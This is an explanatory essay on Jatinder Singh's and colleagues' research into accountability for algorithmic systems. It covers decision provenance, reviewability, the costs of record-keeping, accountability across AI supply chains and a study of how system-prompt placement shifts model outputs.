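# Jatinder Singh's influence on research into AI accountability and auditing

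## From explaining a model to tracing data through a system

Jatinder (Jat) Singh is a computer scientist who studies how organisations can answer for the algorithmic systems they build and use. An algorithmic system is a model together with the software, data, people and procedures through which it has effects. According to the University of Cambridge's profile *Jat Singh*, he is a professor at the Research Centre for Trustworthy Data Science and Security in Germany, with a post at the University of Duisburg-Essen, and a research professor in Cambridge's computer science department. His Cambridge doctorate was in distributed systems (software running across many connected machines) and security. He has also studied some law, run a medical IT startup and worked on health and judicial applications, where the rules on handling information are strict.

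Singh leads the Compliant and Accountable Systems group, which spans the two institutions and works across computer science and law. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe co-wrote all of its main papers on accountability. Group members Chris Norval and Michelle Seng Ah Lee also contributed, as did Michael Veale, then at University College London. Singh had earlier spent several years working with systems researchers such as Jean Bacon, David Eyers and Thomas Pasquier on ways to control and audit how data moves through cloud services. That work probably explains why the group first approached machine learning by asking where the data had been, and only then how the model worked.

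### Actor and forum

People in politics use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration writing about the European Union, compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine or a ruined reputation. The forum need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

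Transparency alone therefore does not amount to accountability. A bank could publish its lending software on a public website and still answer to nobody, because no particular forum has to examine it. Under the definition, which information is useful also depends on who is asking. A court deciding who pays compensation needs different records from an engineer looking for a bug.

Maranke Wieringa applied Bovens's model to algorithms in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020). Wieringa collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and arranged the 93 most important by the model's elements: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content of the account and the consequences. A year later, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adopted Wieringa's interpretation of the model. Singh's group had earlier used a definition that was plainer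 and closer to legal practice. In *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019), accountability means apportioning responsibility for an occurrence and working out who owes whom an explanation of it. Under this definition, people and organisations are accountable, including for what their machines do.

### The appeal of explanation

From about 2016 to 2018, much of the research on algorithmic accountability concerned the model itself. A large part of it developed explainability methods, which make a model's workings or individual outputs understandable to people.

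One reason was that machine-learning software is harder to read than older rule-based software. In rule-based software, a programmer writes the steps that turn card transactions into a fraud warning, and anyone with the code can read them. Machine-learning software derives its own rules from examples, and as Edwards and Veale explained in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the process does not usually favour rules that a human can follow. The public was meanwhile learning that such software influenced decisions on credit, jobs and criminal justice, and opening the "black box" seemed the natural remedy.

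The other reason was a dispute over European law. The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A workshop paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman helped spread the idea that the GDPR also created a "right to an explanation" of such decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contains no such right, and Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right in the same journal that year. Cobbe and her co-authors later suggested that this debate had prompted some of the technical work on explanation.

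Edwards and Veale argued instead that even if the right existed, it would often fail the people it was meant for. Its strongest wording was in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which are not binding. It covered only "solely" automated decisions, so a decision could fall outside it if a person signed off on it. Trade secrets limited what a company had to disclose, and people might never learn that software had made a decision about them. Data protection rights, which belong to individuals, were also a poor fit for algorithmic harms, which typically come from how a system classifies groups. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy" and suggested giving regulators and civil society organisations the power to review whole systems. They were writing before the regulation had begun to apply and before courts had interpreted it.

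### The case against stopping at the model

Cobbe and colleagues give the group's fullest case against relying on explanations. Their first argument is that problems often start outside the model. A model can work as its designers intended and still contribute to a bad decision because someone used it for an unsuitable purpose, made a poor assumption when designing it, or fed it wrong data. An explanation of the model would not reveal these problems. Cobbe and colleagues support the argument with reasoning and known cases, but they do not count failures to show how often this happens. In one case, an applicant in Australia asked how software had calculated a rent subsidy. The applicant got no answer because the system belonged to a third party that held the intellectual property in it, an obstacle that better explanation methods would not have removed.

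Following Jenna Burrell and John Danaher, the authors distinguish three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, processes that a layperson lacks the training to follow, and models that even experts cannot interpret. They also describe what they call unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who commission, build and run a system never think to record what they did. Explainability research addresses the lack of training and the difficulty of the models, but not secrecy or unwitting opacity. They suspect that the emphasis on models makes unwitting opacity worse by drawing attention away from everything else that needs recording.

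An explanation addressed to the person affected leaves that person to understand the model, find the fault and contest the decision. In the authors' view, most people care about what a system is for and what it does to them, and have little interest in its mathematics. Often they cannot opt out of it either. Relying on explanations therefore shifts responsibility for checking the system from the organisation that runs it to the individual, who has the least information. In *Towards accountable algorithmic systems*, Singh says that one aim of his group's research is to reduce these inequalities in information and power.

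The last part concerns the law, which seldom requires an explanation of how a model weighs its inputs. According to Singh and colleagues, legal transparency usually means information about which entities are involved, what is happening to the data in broad terms, and what risks the system carries. For example, the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation allows a company to process personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. If the company bought the data from a supplier that had promised never to use it for advertising, it has to know about the promise to keep it. The company could learn this from a record of who passed on which data, and on what conditions, but not from the model.

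Cobbe and her co-authors accept that explanations help engineers improve models, and some problems can only be found through an explanation, such as a model penalising applicants for their postcode. But they argue against treating an explanation as the account that a forum needs.

Other researchers had made many of these points before the group did, or were making them at the same time. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces the problem back to Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers to accountability that computers create. Singh, Cobbe and Norval cite *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, on the limits of full transparency. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued for holding systems accountable by "looking across them" instead of inside them, a phrase that Cobbe, Lee and Singh quote with approval. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to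 whom?* concluded that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, which is close to Bovens's forum. The philosopher Johnson, at the University of Virginia, has called the focus on algorithms and their opacity a narrow understanding of accountability.

Singh's own contribution to this shift dates from at least 2016, when he wrote "Responsibility & machine learning: Part of a process" with Ian Walden, Jon Crowcroft and Jean Bacon. The group's later papers cite it to support the claims that the operational context of machine learning is neglected and that the workflow in which people build a model needs to be inspected. The broad view was therefore widely shared by 2018, and the group added a proposal for the technical means of acting on it.

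### Decision provenance

Provenance is information on where data came from, how it was processed and where it went. Scientists record it so that others can reproduce their results, and computer scientists, including Singh, had already tried using it for particular compliance problems. *Decision Provenance*, released as a preprint in April 2018 and published in *IEEE Access* in 2019, proposed using it for accountability in general. The paper defines decision provenance as the use of provenance methods to expose "decision pipelines", which comprise the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its effects. It compares this to tracking goods through a supply chain, where a manufacturer that knows the origin of its parts can answer to regulators and customers for the finished product.

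Tracing follows data because data connects the parts of a system. One company's sensor feeds another company's model, whose output goes into a database that a third company queries. Visibility usually ends where data passes from one piece of software or one organisation to the next. Records of these flows are meant to restore that visibility. They show which legal entity supplied or received the data, how each component processed it, and relevant context, such as data protection conditions, the configuration of the system or the actions of staff. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), a later paper from the group, adds business processes and the state of a workflow. Together, such records give an investigator the history of a particular item of data and a wider view of how the systems and their owners interact.

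Decision provenance differs from the documentation that machine-learning researchers had begun to propose at the time. In "Datasheets for Datasets", Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked the makers of a dataset to write down why and how they had assembled it. People fill in a datasheet by hand, typically inside one organisation. Decision provenance relies on software to collect much of the information, and is supposed to follow the data from one organisation to the next.

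#### Two ways of capturing the records

How does a record come into existence? Singh and colleagues take over an established distinction between disclosed and observed provenance.

With disclosed capture, developers build the recording into the application. A bank's programmers might add code that stores the supplier's name, the time and the record number whenever the lending software fetches a credit file. The best place for such code is often the interface through which two programs exchange data. The developers can choose what is relevant and describe it in terms a lawyer would recognise, but the application will not record anything they did not foresee.

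With observed capture, the underlying platform records what happens. An operating system, for example, can automatically keep a time-stamped record, or log, of each flow of data between the programs running on it. This works even if the programs' developers don't cooperate or know about it, so much less goes unrecorded. But the logs can grow extremely large and hard to interpret, and they cover only what happens on that platform. They can show that an employee sent a file outside the organisation, but the employee has to write down why. The authors expect most uses to need both kinds of capture, along with some manual records. Reviewability, the group's later proposal, gives those human and organisational records a much larger role.

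#### A common format

Records from different companies are of little use together unless they share a format. The paper points to PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a credit record or a score. An activity, such as calculating the score, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

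Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a score *was generated by* a calculation, the calculation *used* a credit record, the calculation *was associated with* a bank, and the record *was attributed to* a supplier. An investigator can trace how the score was produced by starting at its node and following the links back. Users can extend the standard with vocabularies for their own field, and researchers had already used it to model compliance with the GDPR. PROV specifies how to write a record down but doesn't ensure that the record is true or complete. The authors treat reliability as an open problem, since the companies that keep the records may have something to lose from them.

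#### After the event and during it

The obvious use of provenance records is to investigate failures. In April and May 2018 Singh co-organised a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, and joined a working group on provenance there whose members included Lilian Edwards. *Towards Accountable Systems* (2018), by Eyers, Millard and colleagues, describes the case this group worked through. A smart home is supposed to alert carers if a mattress sensor indicates that an elderly resident has slept for more than ten hours, but one day the resident stays in bed too long and no alert goes out. If the records contain no data from the sensor, the sensor has probably failed. If they show that the software received and processed sensor data but took some other action, the fault lies in the decision rules. Investigators therefore know where to look before they examine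 the inside of any component, and explanation methods may be most useful at that point. The records can also clear a company by showing that its part of the system did what it should.

Provenance records can serve as evidence, and a system can also use them to decide what to do while it runs. It could reject data that has expired or that came through an unreliable source. It could check where a new input originated and withhold it from a model trained on a different population. It could keep a person's data out of fully automated decisions unless that person has agreed to them. It might also alert users when an app starts passing their data to a new advertising network.

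These were possibilities, as *Decision Provenance* argues for a line of research and reports no working system or trial. It says that work is needed to make the idea a reality, especially across company boundaries, but that a single organisation could benefit immediately from recording provenance internally with its existing tools.

### An invented example: the refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application because a company that supplies credit data made an error.

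| Step | What happens | What the provenance records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, 3 March | Attaches a stranger's unpaid debt to the applicant's file, because the names and birth dates match | Origin of the debt entry, matching rule, time |
| Bank, 10 March | Fetches the file and converts it into inputs for its model | Supplier, file number, time of transfer, conversion step |
| Model, 10 March | Puts the risk of non-payment at 31%; the bank's limit is 20% | Inputs, model version, score |
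| Bank, 10 March | Refuses the loan | Score, limit in force, employee who confirmed the refusal |
| Bank, 12 March | Lowers her overdraft because of the refusal | Link to the refusal |

She would learn from an explanation of the model that the unpaid debt counted most heavily against her. This is accurate and useful, because she knows she has no such debt and can complain. But the model handled the debt correctly, and an engineer who examined it would find no fault to repair. She would not learn from the explanation that the debt came from the supplier, or that the supplier had matched two people by name and birth date alone. The explanation also would not cover the bank's separate decision to lower her overdraft two days later.

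With the provenance records, an investigator can work backwards from the refusal to the score, then to the input, and then to the file that the supplier sent on 10 March. The investigator can then use the supplier's own records to trace the data back to the matching rule. Because the bank stored the inputs and the model version, it can also rerun the calculation without the debt. If the risk then comes out at 12%, the wrong entry changed the decision from approval to refusal, which matters if she claims compensation.

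Tracing the data forwards from the same entry shows what else the error affected. The bank finds the overdraft decision and can reverse it. The supplier can find and notify the other lenders that received the file, and search for other customers whose files went through the same rule. The bank might then add a run-time check that holds back any debt matched only on name and birth date until an employee confirms it.

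The records alone would not have shown that the debt belonged to somebody else. Someone had to compare the entry with the facts, and in this case the applicant did. The records also don't settle who is legally liable. A court might hold the supplier liable, or the bank for trusting it, or both. Tracing anything before 10 March depends on the supplier, which may have kept no record of its matching or may refuse to hand it over. In that case the bank's trail ends at the file it received. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) later called this kind of boundary an "accountability horizon".

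## Choosing what to record, and what record-keeping costs

Provenance records can show an investigator how a wrong debt reached a bank's model. They are less likely to show why the bank chose that supplier, who set the limit at 20%, or whether anyone asked how often the supplier's files contain mistakes. People settle such matters in meetings, contracts and emails. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed reviewability, which extends record-keeping to these choices. An organisation that follows this approach designs its decision process to produce selected records at every stage, so that others can assess the process.

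### The model of administrative law

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts that review these decisions mostly consider how officials made them, and seldom whether the decisions were right. Officials may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. They must consider all the relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant and avoid even the appearance of bias. They have no general duty to give reasons, so judges are used to assessing decisions without a full account of the decision-maker's thinking. Cobbe and colleagues think judges could assess most automated decisions by public bodies in the same way.

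For example, a judge can apply the rule on relevant information to software by looking at the factors the designer chose, the training data, the data staff entered for the decision in question, and the outputs they relied on. The judge does not need to know how the model weighs its inputs. The authors admit that this works less well for proxies, which are factors that stand in for something else, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

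Cobbe and colleagues borrow from judicial review only the practice of examining the whole process, and do not ask private companies to meet the legal standards of government departments. But judicial review also has settled principles and a court that can overturn the decision, and a customer refused by a private lender may have neither. Cobbe and colleagues accept that transparency is of limited use without such means of control.

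### Four stages and twelve steps

The framework divides automated decision-making into four stages, each with its own steps.

| Stage | Steps | Example of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Minutes of the board meeting that approved the system |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Note on which definition of fairness the developers used, and why |
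| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Log of the inputs, the output and what the employee did with it |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | List of who received which records, when and on what legal basis |

Earlier accounts of machine learning as a series of steps concentrated on the model and tended to leave out procurement, impact assessment and what happens after a decision. The first and last stages were added to cover these gaps. Procurement matters because a contract clause can oblige a supplier to hand over information. Such a clause might have helped the Australian applicant in the rent subsidy case.

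Developers building a model make choices that look technical but involve values. One American tool predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice no tool could have satisfied both definitions of fairness, so somebody had to choose between them. If developers record such a choice, others can dispute it.

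The authors insist that records of the decision-making stage show what people actually do, because practice often differs from written procedure. A bank may require an employee to check every refusal, for example, but only a log can show whether the employee opened the file.

Organisations need not take the steps in order, and some systems will not involve all twelve. At each step, the organisation considers who may have to give an account and to which forum. That person could be a manager who commissioned the system, a developer who built it or an employee who uses it. The organisation then uses these answers to decide what to record.

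### Four tests for a record

Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for the information an organisation keeps. It should be relevant to the account that someone is likely to owe, and accurate, by which they mean complete and representative as well as correct. It should also be proportionate, with no more detail than the forum needs, and comprehensible to the people in that forum. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022), which Singh co-wrote, likewise argues that transparency in general achieves little if nobody can understand what an organisation discloses.

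In the invented case of the refused loan, the supplier's matching rule is relevant because a court deciding on liability would want to see it, but a list of every file the bank's server opened that day is irrelevant. The entry saying that an employee confirmed the refusal is correct, but it is incomplete if the employee clicked "confirm" without reading anything. It would be proportionate to keep the credit file that the model used and leave out the applicant's entire spending history. For the record to be comprehensible, the applicant needs a plain sentence naming the company that reported the debt, and the bank's engineer needs the file number and the conversion step.

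The tests can conflict. Logging how long the employee looked at the file would make the bank's record more complete, but it would also mean monitoring the employee more closely. The authors leave organisations to resolve such conflicts according to the context. They say organisations could implement reviewability now, but they base this on legal reasoning and existing documentation methods, and did not try the framework in an organisation.

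### The cost of recording everything

CamFlow, an addition to the Linux operating system, records exchanges of data between programs, files and network connections. Singh co-wrote a 2015 paper on an early version but was not involved in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), in which Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues measured how much recording slowed standard tasks. Building the Linux kernel took 2% longer, and a simulated email server took 11% longer. A web server handled 12% fewer requests per second, and the worst-affected database operation slowed by 22%. The researchers considered these slowdowns tolerable.

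Companies that might use such software have stricter requirements. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed ten security managers and analysed 37 questionnaires about tools that search provenance records for signs of an intruder. The most common answer was that recording should slow a machine by less than 3%. None of the six recording tools with published figures met this target. Their slowdowns ranged from 3.2% to 10.5%, with CamFlow at 9.7%. One detection system built on CamFlow stored about 24.9 gigabytes per machine per day, whereas the managers who gave a figure expected between 15 and 100 megabytes. Most of the managers saw operating cost as the main obstacle to adoption, ahead of accuracy.

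These tools record so much because an intruder might use any file or connection. A narrower log takes far less time and storage. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes a recorder for systems that pass requests between several language models. The recorder added a median of 0.24 milliseconds and about 1.2 kilobytes per request, not counting text that the system had already stored. At that rate, a million requests would take up a little over a gigabyte. Recording in finer detail takes more resources. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that tracking every value in a dataset used so much memory and time that the paper's own system doesn't do it.

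Cost is therefore a strong objection to complete recording and a weak one to logging a short list of events.

### Records that are split up or false

Singh and colleagues expect provenance records to stay with the companies that made them, because the records are bulky and may be sensitive. An investigator would then have to search several archives and match their entries. The companies may also delete their records at different times, and each may be tempted to alter entries that count against it.

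Cryptography can protect records against later changes. In one common design, each new entry in a log includes a code computed from the entries before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. *AuditWeave* (2026) reported that such a log takes 22 millionths of a second per event. That is 93 times as long as a plain list takes, but the delay hardly matters because a typical step in an AI system takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

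Zhao and Hoang (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that earlier systems slowed down badly and lost data under heavy loads. Their own system performed 10 to 25 times better in the most stressful tests and lost almost no data. *vCause* (2026) deals with logs that a cloud provider holds for its customer. The extra data that lets the customer verify the provider's analysis increased storage by about 7% in the more realistic of two tests.

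According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), some machine-learning tools keep detailed records that nobody can verify, and others keep unalterable logs that leave out what happened to individual training examples. Even a perfect chain of records would only reveal that someone had changed an entry, not that the entry was false from the start.

### How staff respond

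The sharpest evidence on how people behave when their employer starts keeping records comes from Singh's own group. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, build on a theory that Philip Agre published in 1993. Agre observed that computers do not simply record work as they find it, because people first have to reorganise the work into units that a computer can register. He called this "capture" and described five phases:

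1. Analysis: someone studies an activity and divides it into basic units.
2. Articulation: they set out how the units may fit together.
3. Imposition: managers or machines make people work in that way.
4. Instrumentation: the organisation installs the means of recording, and people start to adjust their behaviour to it.
5. Elaboration: the organisation stores, audits and analyses the records and puts them to further uses.

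The authors use office attendance as an example. A company that wants its staff in the office may count how often they swipe their cards at the door. Some employees respond by swiping in and leaving soon afterwards, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon reacted by counting only visits of at least two hours. The authors call it "accountability capture" when an organisation reorganises activities in this way to meet demands for accountability.

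To look for it in practice, they recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened this group for experience with algorithmic systems and surveyed 100 people from 21 countries.

| Answer about the respondent's organisation | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It records information about its system automatically | 87 |
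| It still records some information by hand | 47 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 (50 of them judged the changes positive) |
| Staff changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Staff resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23 |
| It has to record information that it would rather not | 16 |
| It has found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16 |

Some of the changes were what a regulator would hope for. One respondent said that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. Others described evasion. In one case, staff altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log could have exposed this if it had covered every edit and the auditor had looked at the edits.

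The survey shows that evasion happens in some workplaces, but not how common it is. Respondents described their own employers, and the researchers did not check the answers against records. Most respondents had five years' experience or less. People who build or manage a system may also judge its effects more favourably than the people it monitors, which makes the 50 positive judgements hard to interpret. The paper does not date the survey, but it cites the Prolific website as accessed in September 2023, so the answers may predate today's AI systems.

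The survey results are also better evidence about ordinary business logging than about the effects of legal duties. Chappidi and colleagues include any record-keeping that could support an account of the system. Of their respondents, 74% said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and only 31% mentioned legal compliance.

### Privacy

Records that help hold a company to account also describe its staff and customers. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 41% said they recorded information about users. Only 18% saw the possible reuse of the data as a concern. One respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling" at work. Cobbe and colleagues had already warned that a leak could harm vulnerable people and that police or surveillance agencies might be interested in the records.

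Data protection law limits record-keeping because it generally requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But deletion can hinder scrutiny. Chappidi and colleagues cite South Wales Police, whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it had not matched. This protected those people's privacy but later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

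### Selecting records in advance

Cobbe and colleagues answer most of these objections by saying that an organisation should not record everything. Besides the storage required and the privacy risks, they point to the "transparency paradox", a term from research by Cynthia Stohl and colleagues for the way too much information can hide what matters. A company might deliberately overwhelm an auditor with documents, or hand over raw logs without considering who has to read them.

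Security teams already have this problem. Dong and colleagues found that engineers wanted each alarm to come with a graph of fewer than 50 items. One system attached its entire record, which exceeded 1.4 million items in one dataset. But short graphs worked well. Two of the ten managers said beginners could understand most graphs after one or two weeks of training, and all ten preferred provenance-based tools to conventional ones.

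Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such tools in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, using data from two services at a large technology company. When users' normal behaviour kept changing, three of the tools wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless items, even with no attack under way. The researchers developed a method that cut the rate from about 25% to about 10%. An auditor reviewing a loan decision also has to find a few important entries among many others, though the comparison is loose because the auditor does not face a stream of alarms.

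Selective recording requires someone to predict what an investigator will ask. CamFlow lets its users choose what to capture, and Pasquier and colleagues found that leaving out two kinds of detail reduced the data by 20% in a small test. They say the reduction can be far larger if only certain programs or users matter, but warn that a selective record is no longer guaranteed to be complete, so users must understand what information their purpose requires. Users need a record of every flow into a piece of data to establish where it came from, and every flow out of it to establish where it went. In the loan case, a bank that had recorded only incoming data could trace the false debt to the supplier but could not find its own later decision to lower the overdraft.

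*DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on storing security logs, notes that some methods save space by discarding file operations that look redundant, even though investigators rely heavily on those operations to detect ransomware, which locks a victim's files. The paper also cites an industry estimate that intruders go unnoticed for more than 188 days on average, so an organisation may have to store logs for half a year before it discovers an intrusion.

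Whoever chooses what to record also gains power. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register by researchers outside the group, draws on earlier work arguing that disclosure involves political choices about what counts as accountable knowledge. This is a problem for reviewability, which leaves much of the choice to the organisation under scrutiny. A bank could decide in good faith that complaints about its supplier were not relevant. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that standards and guidance from regulators could help. These would take part of the decision away from the organisation.

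A system has only a few contracts, impact assessments and formal approvals, so an organisation can keep them all. It can also prepare for questions that the law already requires it to answer, such as who supplied a person's data. Faults that nobody has imagined are harder to prepare for, and most of the relevant evidence lies in the large volume of data that a system produces while it runs. Pasquier and colleagues describe an arrangement in which software checks a few known rules as data flows through the system, while a separate archive keeps the full record for later investigations. The archive makes it less likely that something important is missing, but it brings back the storage costs and privacy risks that selective recording was supposed to avoid.

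## Accountability when many companies supply one AI system

An organisation can document its own work thoroughly and still depend on companies that keep no records or refuse to share them. Cobbe, Singh and Michael Veale addressed this problem in a 2023 paper. They argued that research on algorithmic accountability had concentrated on single organisations, and cited the group's own paper on reviewability as one example. They compared studying a company apart from its suppliers and customers to studying a model apart from the organisation around it. The group's earlier work on decision provenance had already followed data between companies, so this criticism applies mainly to its work on reviewability.

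Their argument starts from the "many hands" problem. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Dennis Thompson wrote about it among public officials in 1980, and Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996, when teams already wrote most software and often used other people's components. At that time, a vendor typically combined the components into one product and sold copies of it. Today many components stay on their makers' machines, and the makers can change or withdraw them at any time.

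When AI is sold "as a service", the provider trains a model and runs it on servers that it owns or rents. The customer's software sends an input, such as a photograph, over the internet and gets a result back, and the provider charges for each request. Customers avoid the cost of collecting data and training a model. Smaller customers have to accept a standard contract, and the provider usually checks little about who they are or what they plan to do. Customers may also resell what they buy. Universities, for example, have bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

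### Four features of supply chains

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for the organisations, linked by data flows, that together produce, deploy and use an AI system. These organisations depend on one another, but rarely equally. An application may stop working if its AI provider withdraws a service, while losing one customer barely affects the provider, so the provider can dictate terms. Faults also pass from providers to the applications that use their services. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some demographic groups, every application that uses it has the same weakness.

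The connections between companies also change, sometimes from one request to the next, although pairs of companies often deal with each other for years. Software that detects a face in a video may send the image to a second company for identification, and a match may trigger an alert from a third. If the software detects no face, the other two companies are not involved. An investigator may therefore only be able to establish afterwards which companies were involved.

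The largest providers operate in many markets and at several stages of production. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres, sell access to models and run consumer products, and they can use data from paying customers to improve their models. This integration has limits, since companies often contract out the labelling of training data to low-paid workers in poorer countries, where weaker labour and privacy laws can also reduce the companies' legal risk.

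The fourth feature is consolidation around these three companies. Even a specialist with its own model usually rents computers from one of them. The paper's example is OpenAI, which at the time used only Microsoft's cloud.

### The accountability horizon

A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps those they deal with in turn. Its accountability horizon is the point beyond which it cannot see who is involved or what they do. For example, a letting company might use an app to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency, with five firms contributing to the service.

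| Firm | Contribution | Other firms it knows of | What it knows about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Marks sample messages as urgent or not urgent | Model developer, cloud company | Few samples were in poor English |
| Model developer | Trains a language model, partly on these samples | Labelling firm, cloud company | The model's average accuracy in tests |
| Cloud company | Sells access to the model | Model developer, app maker | How many requests the app maker sends |
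| App maker | Builds the app | Model developer, cloud company, letting company | The instructions it gave the model |
| Letting company | Uses the app | App maker, cloud company | Many tenants write poor English, and some report gas leaks |

A tenant who speaks little English reports a smell of gas in two misspelt words, and the app puts the message near the bottom of the list. The labelling firm knew that the samples contained few messages like this one, and the letting company knew that overlooking one could be fatal, but neither firm knows that the other exists.

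The model developer cannot assess this risk for them. It can measure how often the model misjudges messages in general, but it does not know that anyone relies on the model to find gas leaks. The letting company can judge how much harm a missed message would do, but it cannot inspect the samples or have them changed, and the developer may replace the model next month. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably, so risk management is arguably not an appropriate way to govern such systems.

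This last conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The letting company could run a few hundred old repair requests through the app and see where the dangerous ones end up, without knowing how anyone trained the model. Such a test could show that the app fails on misspelt messages but not why, and the company would still need other firms to fix the fault. It would also have to think of testing for poor English, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

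Datasheets and model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses and test results, do not close the gap. A good datasheet from the labelling firm would mention the shortage of messages in poor English, but it would cover only one dataset and not the products that used it. The letting company also can't ask for a datasheet from a firm it has never heard of. The labelling firm cannot tell who might demand an account from it, so it may not know what to record. This makes reviewability harder to apply, because organisations are meant to choose their records with a particular forum in mind.

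Information can also lose accuracy as firms pass it on. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues modelled a chain as a graph and defined "hidden interactions" as those too many steps away for a participant to see. They considered a developer that must explain a hiring tool's predictions but cannot freely probe the models it buys, so it must build on its suppliers' explanations. In their mathematical analysis and experiments, the developer's explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

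### Controllers and processors

The GDPR divides responsibility for personal data between two roles. A controller decides why and how to process the data and carries most of the legal duties, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. This division works well when a company hires a printer to post letters to its customers, because the company gives the instructions.

Under data protection law, the customer of an AI service is probably the controller, and the provider may be only a processor. The customer would then be responsible for a system it cannot inspect, while the provider would count as a subordinate even though it sets the terms of the contract. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts even when they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers for that purpose.

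The EU's Court of Justice has made the division less strict by ruling that several organisations can be controllers within one chain, that a controller need not have access to the data if it influences the processing, and that the facts count for more than the contract. But a provider's claim can be overturned only if somebody goes to court or persuades a regulator to investigate. Joint controllers also have to agree on how to share their duties, which is hard if they don't know about each other. The paper criticised the draft EU AI Act on similar grounds.

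### Partial remedies

Cobbe and colleagues say they offer no concrete technical or organisational proposals and hope to shift the focus of research, though they mention several measures that could push back the accountability horizon.

One way to improve accountability is to track data as it passes between companies, as in decision provenance. This could extend beyond the first few steps of the supply chain if each firm keeps and shares its records. Another is to require AI providers to ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as in the "know your customer" checks used in finance. A cloud company would then learn about an app maker's plans, but perhaps nothing about the letting company that uses the app. Providers could also monitor their services for misuse, though this would likewise reveal little about companies further along the chain.

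The accountability horizon also limits disclosure duties. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But a controller that does not know can name categories of recipient instead, such as "IT suppliers", from which a tenant would learn very little.

The AI bill of materials, a newer form of disclosure, lists the models, data and other components in a product. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency argued in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and the data they depend on. The G7 countries' agencies supported the idea in 2025 and 2026. The letting company could learn from such a list which model the app uses, but not how well the model handles a misspelt message about gas.

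### Effects that pass between components

Companies also shape each other's systems through system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The model's developer may write some of these instructions, and the company building an application may add more. Neither company necessarily sees the other's instructions, and users usually see none of them.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats information differently when it appears in a system prompt. Singh is the last of the paper's four authors. The team used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian" or "union leader". They told each model whom it was talking to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked it to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Software then scored how negative each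 text was.

For each group described, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative scores across all audiences, then averaged these differences over the groups. A high average means the model's portrayal of a group depends heavily on who is asking. The table shows how much higher the average was when the audience was stated in the system prompt than when it was stated in the user's message.

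| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

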